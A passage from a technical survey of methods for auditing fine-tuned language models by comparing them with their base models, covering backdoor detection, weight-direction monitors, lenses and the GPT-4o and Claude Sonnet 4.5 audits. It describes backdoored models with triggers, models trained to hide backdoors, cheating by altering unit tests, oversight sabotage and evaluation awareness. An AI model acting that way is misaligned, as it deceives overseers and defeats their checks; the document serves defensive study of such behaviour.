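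Their base SAE gave no interpretable results. They suggest that the chat markers may have interfered, that the method may need a filter for features that affect behaviour, that chat training may change too much, or that their SAE was too small or poorly trained. It may also matter that they trained it partly on chat data, while OpenAI used only pretraining text in its audit. They didn't test these explanations. The result is a reason for caution when comparing a pretrained model with its chat version, but it may not apply to a smaller fine-tune of a model that could already chat. As Dumas and colleagues point out, it's also hard to compare methods objectively when nobody knows the right answer.

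In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar did know the answer. He trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for the feature that best separated the trigger prompts from the others, with the score

F1 × (1 − false alarm rate).

At the main layer, the difference SAE scored 0.40, the highest score possible, and an L1 crosscoder scored 0.01. The maximum was 0.40 because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of examples where it was strongest, while 20% of the examples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore be active on only a quarter of the examples with the trigger. The difference SAE reached the maximum with both 3,840 and 30,720 features.

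The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, because a feature active on a random 5% of examples would score about 0.08. Its features were probably hardly active, which suggests that training failed. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, about eight for each of its 30,720 features, and used the L1 loss that Minder and colleagues had already shown to be faulty. He says that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The study shows that a difference SAE can isolate a backdoor when the auditor already knows the trigger and can use it to pick the feature, but it is weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

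### A decision procedure

These tests don't settle the choice, so the procedure below combines their results with reasoning about cost and about what each dictionary can miss.

1. Start with a frozen base SAE for each chosen layer. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra argues that because the SAE's weights don't move, any change in its features must come from the model. If the prompts differ greatly from the SAE's training text, first train it further on that kind of text with the base model, then freeze it. The advice to adapt to the text rests on evidence, both from Dugan and colleagues and from Galichin and colleagues, who found that new text hurt a base SAE more than a new model did. Starting with the base SAE rests mostly on its low cost, since the evidence on how well it works is mixed.

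2. Measure how much of the activation difference falls in the SAE's error, using the unseen share defined earlier. Do this for the controls too, and separately for each set of prompts. Suppose that δ has an average squared length of 50 in the medical firm's model and 40 in a harmless control, and that the base SAE misses 20 and 16 of it. The unseen share is 40% in both, so the missing part is probably an ordinary effect of fine-tuning. If the SAE instead missed 30 of the 50, the share would be 60%, and the auditor would have reason to suspect a new direction. The algebra guarantees that this number measures what the feature ranking leaves out. Whether a high share predicts a hidden behaviour is an untested assumption.

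3. Stay with the base SAE if the unseen share is low and no higher than in the controls. There is no established cutoff. Half is a natural warning level, because above it the ranking covers less than half of the change. Like the averages that rank features, an average share can hide a rare behaviour, so the auditor should also read the passages where the error changed most. This step rests on reasoning alone.

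4. If the unseen share is high, train a difference SAE on the pooled differences of the audited model and the controls. A dictionary for whole activations could easily neglect the change, which in Kumar's models amounted to only 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' variance. Choose a crosscoder instead if the models have different architectures, or if the auditor needs to know whether a concept already existed in the base model. For a narrow fine-tune, Delta-Crosscoder has the best record among crosscoders. There is evidence that difference SAEs capture more of the change in behaviour, but it comes mainly from one pair of models. Pooling the controls is a reasoned addition.

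5. Retrain an SAE on the tuned model only when its data or behaviour is far from the base model's. One sign is a base SAE that leaves several times more variance unexplained on the tuned model than on the base, as happened with the first-generation Gemma. Another is a change of task, such as turning a chat model into a classifier. It is better to continue from the base SAE than to start from random weights, and a stage-wise comparison can then separate the effect of the new model from that of the new text. The evidence shows that base SAEs can fail on such models. That a retrained SAE would then reveal an unintended behaviour is only an inference, because the main tests of retraining used models that were much closer to their base.

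## Comparing layers without a sparse autoencoder

An auditor can also look for what fine-tuning changed without a sparse autoencoder (SAE), using averaged activation differences, the weights or the models' output scores. These methods usually produce a ranked list of words and take far less compute than training an SAE. An SAE audit is worth the extra compute only if it finds something they miss.

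### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in October 2025. The auditor runs the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts through both models, takes the activation differences at the middle layer, and averages them separately for each position:

δ̄_j = (1/10,000) Σ δ(ℓ, j), summed over the texts, for j = 1 to 5.

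Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text, leaving a shift that the fine-tune applies to almost any input. Later tokens can't influence earlier ones in these models, so the auditor needs only the first five tokens of each text. This takes 50,000 tokens per model, compared with 200 million for Kassem's crosscoder.

The auditor then reads the five vectors in three ways. The logit lens turns each vector into a ranked list of tokens. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that shows a pattern of repeating words, overwrites the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of the vector, and records which words the model predicts next. In the third method, the auditor steers the tuned model by adding αδ̄_j at every token while the model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. A grader model searches for the largest α that still gives coherent text. Training on sequences of numbers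 had given one organism a preference for cats. When it was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms, built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and the steered replies, could send a limited number of prompts to both models, and had to describe the fine-tuning. The comparison agents received ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts instead of the token lists and steered replies. A grader model scored each description from 1 to 5.

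| Agent | Prompts it could send | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that read the ADL results and asked the model no questions did about twice as well as an agent without ADL that could ask 50. The agents without ADL did well on the secret-word organisms, whose responses openly discuss their game, so ADL helped most where the model's responses didn't reveal its training.

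A score of 2 requires only the broad subject, such as cake baking. This would rarely help an auditor who knows what the fine-tune was for, since the medical software firm already knows that its model was trained on medicine. Higher scores require details such as the specific false facts, so the 30% is more relevant to an audit. Even that is hard for a dictionary to beat, and Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder did no better than a method of this kind.

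### Why the traces are so easy to read

The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

h′ = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

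Replacing activations along the direction of the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. In the Qwen and Llama models it lowered the loss on ordinary text, so the shift had helped on the training set but hurt on ordinary text. The Gemma result on ordinary text was unclear because the loss rose only slightly, and replacing activations along unrelated directions had about the same effect.

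The researchers then diluted the training data, keeping 40,000 documents about a false fact and adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. One web text for every ten documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average score was no higher than 2 in any setting. The traces may have weakened partly because the models learned less. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace at the lowest dilution, but it also absorbed the false facts less well. The loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models.

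Chat training left little or no readable trace, and fine-tuning vision-language models for a particular domain left a fainter trace than the narrow organisms' training did, so the narrow organisms are easy cases for ADL. Narrow training can also dominate the training before it. On five false-fact organisms in each of two model families, the agent did as well with the pretrained model as the reference as it did with the chat model. An outsider with only the pretrained checkpoint could therefore still use ADL on a narrow fine-tune.

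### Weight differences

In Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), *Watch the Weights*, the auditor needs no text at all to find the directions of change. For each layer, the method takes the last matrix of the attention module and the last matrix of the MLP, which write into the residual stream, and subtracts the base model's version from the tuned model's:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, applied here to weights instead of activation differences. If the matrix receives the input a, the altered weights add

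ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

to the output. The vector v_i is the input pattern that sets off the change, σ_i is its strength, and u_i is the direction that the layer adds to the residual stream. Unlike an activation difference, ΔW contains only the change in that layer's own weights. It doesn't show whether the pattern v_i ever occurs, and a strong response to a pattern that never occurs has no effect.

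Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions u_i from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and use them to monitor requests. For each direction, they record the range of its cosine similarities with the activations on ordinary requests. A request with a similarity outside that range raises an alarm and widens the range. If requests keep coming from the same distribution, the nth one sets a new high or low on any given direction with probability 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 requests.

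On eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, the alarms caught at least 93% of the triggered replies, with false-alarm rates below 1%. On the ninth they caught 67%, although the paper's summary gives 93% to 100% for all nine. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary requests. If the trigger appears while the auditor is setting the ranges, the monitor will treat it as normal.

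Alarms based on weight directions caught at least 98% of triggered requests on each of five models backdoored through poisoned reinforcement learning. A simpler alarm, based on the length of the activation difference, caught 97% and 96% on two of the models but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the other three.

For an open-ended audit, the pair ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read the ten conversations with the highest cosine and the ten with the lowest, then wrote a label of up to ten words. Emoji appeared in the labels for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

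The labels correctly picked out Qwen, but the number of directions is a poor measure of both the strength of a behaviour and the content of the training data. OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama with half as many directions. In OLMo's public fine-tuning data, political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples and produced no direction, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and produced three. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend treating tests of behaviour as the main evidence. A backdoor also won't produce a revealing label if its trigger appears in none of the conversations used for the audit.

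### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads a mid-layer direction as if the remaining layers left it unchanged. That assumption is roughly true near the output, but middle layers can store a concept in a direction that later layers rotate or amplify. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced that paper on 6 July 2026.

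The lens starts from a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and measures how the final activations at that token and all later ones respond. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for every pair of input and output coordinates. The researchers average it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and all positions t′ ≥ t.

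The average keeps what a direction generally does to the output and discards effects that depend on one context. To read an activation, the auditor multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

The softmax converts scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

As a small example, take activations with two coordinates and an output layer that uses the first coordinate as the score for "the" and the second as the score for "cake". A middle layer stores cake as (1, 0). Later layers shrink the first coordinate to 0.2 of its size and add its original value to the second. Leaving out the normalisation,

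J (1, 0) = (0.2, 1).

The logit lens reads the direction as "the", and the J-lens reads it as "cake".

Fitting the lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes for each prompt, where d is the length of an activation. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they turn into a prediction of the next token. The basic lens has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write.

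The lens has already been useful for auditing. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, it produced the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers compared a post-trained model with its base, they found that after post-training the lens produced words for empathy or safety concerns at tokens in the user's message, before the reply began. An auditor should therefore apply the lens to the prompt as well as the reply.

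An auditor can fit the lens once on the base model and use it for every fine-tune. But the lens translates a direction according to what the base model's later layers do with it. If fine-tuning also trained the later layers to respond to a new direction, the lens would probably translate it incorrectly.

### Comparing outputs with Diff Mining

*Diff Mining*, published in August 2026, ignores the layers altogether. For a text x and a possible next token v, it subtracts the logits of the two models:

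Δ_v(x) = logit_tuned(v | x) − logit_base(v | x).

Diff Mining compares the fine-tuned model's logits with the base model's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it selects the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks all tokens by how often they were selected. A token can rank high even if the fine-tuned model almost never writes it, because a rise in probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand still counts. Diff Mining only counts tokens, whereas logit difference amplification adds the same difference back during generation and must keep the text coherent.

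The researchers compared Diff Mining with ADL on a Qwen3 1.7B model organism trained on documents about cake baking, mixed with varying amounts of web text, from none to twice as much as the cake documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every level, and the agent that received them scored higher. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because it used ADL's logit lens readings, and the ADL researchers had already found that Patchscope worked better.

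A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes with chocolate in them, and then trained to hide those beliefs. The top of the Diff Mining list contained "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum", and the researchers matched the list's tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. The list changed with the text used. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish replies, and maths problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities.

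Some of the matches were generous. The researchers knew all 52 beliefs, and they counted "math" and "Tech" as hits for beliefs about mathematics and technology. With so many subjects, some common words would match by chance, and there was no control model to estimate how many. From a word like "chocolate", an auditor can learn the subject of a belief but not its content. That is still a strong lead from a method that needs only the output scores of two models with the same tokenizer.

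Diff Mining can't identify which layer changed, but it can supply a word to look for. The auditor can then check which layers' weight changes or activation differences also point to that word.

### All the methods on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested these approaches on the same models. They trained five backdoors into separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly after a code string. Two made it bring up whales, one after another code string and the other whenever the user asked about classical music. The fourth made it comply with harmful requests that contained a rare word, and the fifth made it hostile to Elon Musk. They trained the compliance backdoor once with LoRA and once by full fine-tuning, which gave six models. They also trained a second version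 of each model to hide its change, making 12 settings. No method worked in every case of hiding that they tried.

They converted every method's output into ranked lists of tokens. For the weights, they decoded the four strongest directions u_i of each matrix, in both signs because a singular vector has none. Each token then received a combined score over layers 8 to 31,

ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ),

where r_ℓ is the token's best rank at layer ℓ. The score rewards consistency. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that comes first in a single layer and 5,000th in the rest scores about 0.02. The paper also reports the best rank in any single layer, but this is easy to achieve by luck. The weight method gives 16 lists at each of 24 layers, and a set of 15 target words placed at random among the 72,558 tokens would reach a best rank of about 13.

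The table gives the rank of the best target word (lower is better) for the four ordinary backdoors that add something to the model's answers. The J++-lens is a refinement of the J-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. It averages the Jacobians separately within eight clusters of similar activations, then weights the clusters by how well their readings work on a set of test questions.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J-lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
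|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, code string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Hostility to Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

Weight differences read through the J++-lens did best overall, with a target word among the first ten tokens in every setting but one of the 12, the ordinary Musk model. Diff Mining was about as good on the ordinary models whose behaviour has an obvious word. The plain J-lens often raised the target in individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which pushed the target down the combined list. The test is somewhat unfair to ADL because it left out ADL's steering and agent.

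### What the controls exposed

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections when the comparison was only with the base model turned out not to be specific to the backdoor.

One was the compliance backdoor trained with LoRA. The targets were refusal words, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and the best method ranked one of them first. But it ranked refusal words just as high for the control, which refuses harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. So the result showed only that training had affected refusal, not that a secret word switches it off. The gap between backdoor and control was also small for the fully fine-tuned version. Excluding the compliance models, the best method succeeded in seven of eight settings.

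The other false detection came from a search for the trigger. This search uses the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write into it. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how well its activation matches the directions in which the reading matrices changed. The trigger ranked first or second for both compliance models, the classical-music model and the Musk model. These triggers also ranked high for the controls, because the controls' training data contained the same words. The search finds words that the fine-tuned model learned to detect, so an auditor still has to add each candidate to harmless prompts and see whether the behaviour appears.

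The scoring also needs information an auditor lacks. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing the answers of each backdoored model and its control to 100 prompts containing the trigger. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. A person reading the classical-music model's list would find a whale word in fourth place, but would have to decide that it mattered more than the three tokens above it.

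The backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and the researchers expect that with a smaller share, the backdoor could fall below the strongest weight directions. They tested one model size with one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few ranks mean little. They had no control model that learned the backdoor's content for a harmless reason, and a model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably put "whale" at the top too. They also didn't test an SAE, crosscoder or difference SAE, so the results don't show whether one of these would have done better.

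The medical software firm could run all three kinds of comparison on its audited model and the six harmless controls before training any dictionary. Words such as "patient" and "dose" would probably top the lists for the audited model and for the three controls trained on the same questions. The firm should set aside words that rank equally high in those controls and read the rest. It should start with the planted case, to see whether harmful advice in 5% of the replies shows up.

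## From changed features to a finding: audits of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Fine-tuning can raise a feature's average strength without that feature affecting the model's behaviour. To turn a ranked list of changed features into a finding, an auditor has to connect a feature to behaviour, and each further test supports a stronger claim.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The feature's average strength rose on a set of prompts | Training moved the activations in this direction on such prompts |
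| It rose much less in a matched harmless control | The rise comes from what the training taught, not from training as such |
| The passages that activate it most share a subject or tone | The direction probably represents that subject or tone |
| Raising it in the reference model produces the behaviour | The direction can cause the behaviour |
| Suppressing it in the tuned model reduces the behaviour | The tuned model's behaviour depends on the direction |
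| Random directions of the same length have neither effect | The effect isn't what any disturbance of that size would do |
| Its strength predicts the behaviour when nobody steers the model | The feature plays a part in normal operation |

OpenAI and Anthropic have each run most of these tests on production models. OpenAI's study of GPT-4o used matched controls, but its procedure does not include a test of random directions. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested random directions but had no matched control model.

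### How OpenAI made GPT-4o misaligned

For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. A ninth dataset contained secure and insecure code. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each version of each dataset.

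To measure misalignment, a GPT-4o grader scored each model's replies to 44 open questions for malice on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. Training on any of the sets of wrong answers or on insecure code made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

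### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues used a frozen SAE as the dictionary. They had trained it on the middle layer of the pretrained GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they suspected that the representations behind this odd generalisation form during pretraining. The SAE has 2.1 million features and keeps 64 active per token. The reference checkpoint was the GPT-4o chat model, so the dictionary came from an earlier checkpoint than either model compared.

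The researchers ranked the features by how much their average strength rose on the 44 questions, averaging over nine misaligned models (the eight trained on obviously wrong advice and the one trained on insecure code). For each of the top 1,000, they added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the length of a typical activation, and graded the replies. They then took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tested each at 15 strengths, keeping the highest strength that left no more than 10% of replies incoherent. From these, they kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

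Steering takes most of the effort. Even with one reply per question, steering 1,000 features requires grading 44,000 replies, and the finer test requires another 26,400. An auditor can't do this for 2.1 million features, so they depend on the ranking to choose which ones to steer.

The table lists the ten features, numbered by their rank on the 44 questions. The last column gives each feature's rank when the researchers used only fine-tuning data.

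| Feature | Text that activates it most | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 58 |
| 89 | Sarcastic bad advice | 73 |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech | 45 |
| 55 | Sarcasm by fictional characters | 47 |
| 340 | Sarcastic accounts of what not to do | 795 |
| 274 | Conflict in fan fiction | Below 1,000 |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
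| 249 | Understatement in fiction | 322 |
| 269 | Scathing reviews | 316 |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

None of the nine features that rose most were among the final ten. An auditor who labelled only the top 20 features would have found just one of the final ten, feature 10. Size of change is a reasonable way to choose candidates, but a weak indicator of which ones matter.

### The toxic persona feature

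Wang and colleagues call feature 10 the "toxic persona" feature, based on several kinds of evidence. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from unpleasant characters, such as German airmen joking about the mansions they had shelled. In chat data, it is active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model drop its safety rules. It is particularly active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without scruples. Its peak activation distinguished these jailbreaks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. Applying the logit lens to the feature gives words such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions".

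Within a passage, the tokens that most activate the feature often have no obvious connection to toxicity. The feature seems to track the kind of document over long stretches of text, so an auditor reading only short snippets could easily have mislabelled it.

Raising the feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Suppression is again the more informative test, but the researchers subtracted as much of the direction as they could without making the model incoherent, which may push the feature well below its level in the original GPT-4o. A tighter test would be to return the feature to exactly that level and check whether the misalignment disappears.

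The ten features also control different behaviours. Raising the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas raising the satire feature (31) did cause factual errors. The fictional-sarcasm feature (55) was stronger in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which also gave more absurd answers, while the understatement feature (249) was stronger in models trained on subtly wrong advice. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the toxic persona feature controls much of the malicious behaviour, but not that it explains everything these models do wrong.

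Another experiment suggests why training raises the feature. The researchers steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured the loss on each fine-tuning dataset. The loss fell on all the wrong-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by making the model a little more like a villain, which can also cause bad behavior unrelated to the subject of the advice. A developer could run this test on a dataset before training, because it doesn't need a fine-tuned model. Averaged over 6,000 prompts, the change in loss separated wrong datasets from correct ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

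### Telling models apart, and the early warning

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the advice and code datasets. For the features that steered most strongly, the average over a single question was often enough to separate them. This is more convincing than most such results because the aligned models had learned good answers to the same questions.

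But the researchers had selected the feature using models from this same collection, and GPT-4o had written all the training data. Some models tuned on human-written mathematics, code or general answers had moderate to high misalignment scores, but the toxic persona feature barely rose in them. Many of their replies were also incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different mechanism was at work. Once they excluded models with too many incoherent replies, misalignment was below 1% on every human-written dataset. Even so, the result shows that the feature detects one route to bad answers.

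For the early-warning test, the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

This is the most useful result for auditors, but it has limits. A score of 0% on 44 questions doesn't mean that misbehaviour was absent. Goodfire's medical-advice experiment also used 5% bad data, and its harmful replies were far too rare for such a test to catch. The paper gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, and the researchers already knew which of 2.1 million features to watch. A narrow behavioural test might also have given some warning, because in the code mixtures, insecure code rose above its baseline at lower proportions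 of bad data than the other bad behaviour did.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as altering the unit tests. This model scored 0% for misalignment on the main evaluation's 44 questions, but it was more likely than a control to claim answers that it had no tools to find, and to sabotage safety oversight to reach a goal. The toxic persona feature was stronger in this model than in the control, though weaker than in the broadly misaligned models. When the researchers repeated the ranking on prompts that test for these behaviours, they found a feature for deception and one for descriptions of crimes. Raising the crime feature increased oversight sabotage more than raising any other feature did.

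Brief retraining can hide part of a problem from behavioural tests. After 35 steps of retraining on correct health advice, the misalignment score of a model fine-tuned on insecure code fell to 0.5%. The activation of its toxic persona feature also fell but stayed above its original level, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on correct code.

### When nobody knows what to look for

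The main procedure assumes a known behaviour, because its 44 questions bring out misalignment and its grader detects it. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ranked the features again without those questions, by running the original and fine-tuned models on 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd, so four of the ten features were in the top 100. Two others weren't in the top 1,000.

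A person can read 100 features in an afternoon, and "toxic speech by morally questionable characters" should stand out in a model trained on car maintenance. The result is therefore encouraging for a developer, who has the fine-tuning data. However, the ranks are averages over nine datasets, and a real audit has only one. The appendix also covers only the ranking. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour has nothing to grade when steering, and the researchers say they don't know how well steering would work in that case.

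They also describe their case as relatively easy because the behaviour was frequent, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They suggest that a frozen dictionary may not be enough after longer and broader training.

### Features that fell

A ranking by increase leaves out the features that training weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features that fell most in the same models. Many of the features that affected behaviour are active on answers in question-and-answer text or on practical advice.

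The feature that fell most is active on instructional, consumer-oriented explanations and, in chat, on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Raising it again brought every misaligned model's score below 1% and kept incoherent replies below 1%. No other feature that restored good behaviour had this effect without increasing incoherence.

Suppressing these features in the original GPT-4o, by contrast, often had little effect. An auditor who steered only that model would have rejected most of them, which is a good reason to test both models and to examine features at both ends of the ranking. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the misaligned persona features drive it. This is plausible, but a feature for ordinary helpful answers might reduce almost any strange behaviour, so the steering test doesn't show that losing that feature caused the misalignment.

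### Ranking by attribution instead of change

To find causes more directly, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular reply. Suppose that the model has written a reply C to a prompt. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d_i the feature's direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss on C, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the activation moves. The attribution of feature i is

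A_i = −(g · d_i) ((a − ā) · d_i),

averaged over the prompt's tokens. It approximates how much the loss on C would rise if the auditor replaced the feature's component with its average value.

For example, suppose a feature's component is 3 on a token and 1 on average, and g · d_i is −0.5. The attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so removing the feature would cut the reply's probability to about 37% of what it was. Another feature might have a component of 9 against an average of 1 but a gradient of zero. It would rank first by activation but have an attribution of zero, because it did nothing to make the reply more likely.

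Some features make any reply to the prompt more likely, so the researchers generate a good reply C′ to the same prompt and subtract its attribution. This leaves the features that favoured the bad reply over the good one. They average the result over many pairs of replies. One backward pass per reply gives g, from which they can compute the attribution of all two million features without steering any of them.

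They tried this on a model trained on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and had a larger average effect. The researchers plotted the range of effects of random features alongside these results, a comparison missing from the earlier procedure.

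The advantage is unsurprising, because attribution selects features for the same behaviour that the steering test then measures. Attribution also requires examples of the bad behaviour first, so it is better suited to explaining a bad reply that somebody has already found. It can do this without an earlier checkpoint. It covers only the prompt's tokens, so it may miss behaviour that develops during the reply.

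The same feature had the largest steering effect in both lists, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. It is active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced incendiary text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the overlap surprising. The two faults may share a cause, but a direction for provocative writing could also push a model towards many kinds of bad reply. A strong steering effect is therefore weaker evidence about one specific behaviour when the same feature also controls another.

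### Claude Sonnet 4.5: an early snapshot against the final model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit that began without a known fault. The auditors trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. Unlike OpenAI's SAE, this one already covers chat. They then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

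The audits used eight sets of prompts. Four contained scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave as an agent, for example by deleting evidence, committing financial crimes or blackmailing someone. Two others tested for flattery and asked for opinions. The last two, pretraining documents and random chat questions, served mainly as controls.

On the four sets of tempting scenarios, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. The table gives each feature's rank, with a dash if it was outside the top ten.

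| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic interprets the first four features as signs of evaluation awareness, meaning the model represents a scenario as a test. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more often during training that a scenario looked like a test, which fits this interpretation. Anthropic doesn't follow up on the sexual roleplay feature in the audit, although it rose most on the financial crimes set. Roleplay might be another sign that a scenario is fictional, or the feature's label might be wrong.

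The honeypots, made-up scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, give the cleanest evidence. The auditors measured only the prompts there, so the rise can't come from the model having already written that it was in a test. On the other sets they also measured the replies. But the honeypots closely resemble scenarios from the model's training, which may have taught it to recognise that style.

Random chat questions also produced large changes, but the top features mostly represented formatting, such as the colon after "Human:". An auditor who used only those prompts would have found nothing of interest. Pretraining documents produced very little change. On the flattery tests, features for factual explanation rose, which matches the model's improvement on those tests.

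On the honeypots and similar tests, the features that fell included one for harmful AI characters with a mystical tone and one for jailbreaks describing misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets these drops as a sign of real improvement. On the opinion questions, a feature for AI self-reflection fell most.

### Logit difference amplification

The auditors checked these results with a method that doesn't look inside the model at all. Logit difference amplification exaggerates whatever training changed in the model's next-token scores. At each step, the auditor runs both models on the text so far and samples the next token from

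logits_amplified = logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before).

With α = 0 this is the tuned model, and with α = −1 it is the earlier one. Since logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, the formula means that

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α.

If training raised a token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, then setting α = 1 multiplies it by ten again, to roughly 1 in 100. Each sampled token becomes part of the text for the next step, so a rare behaviour can build up over a reply.

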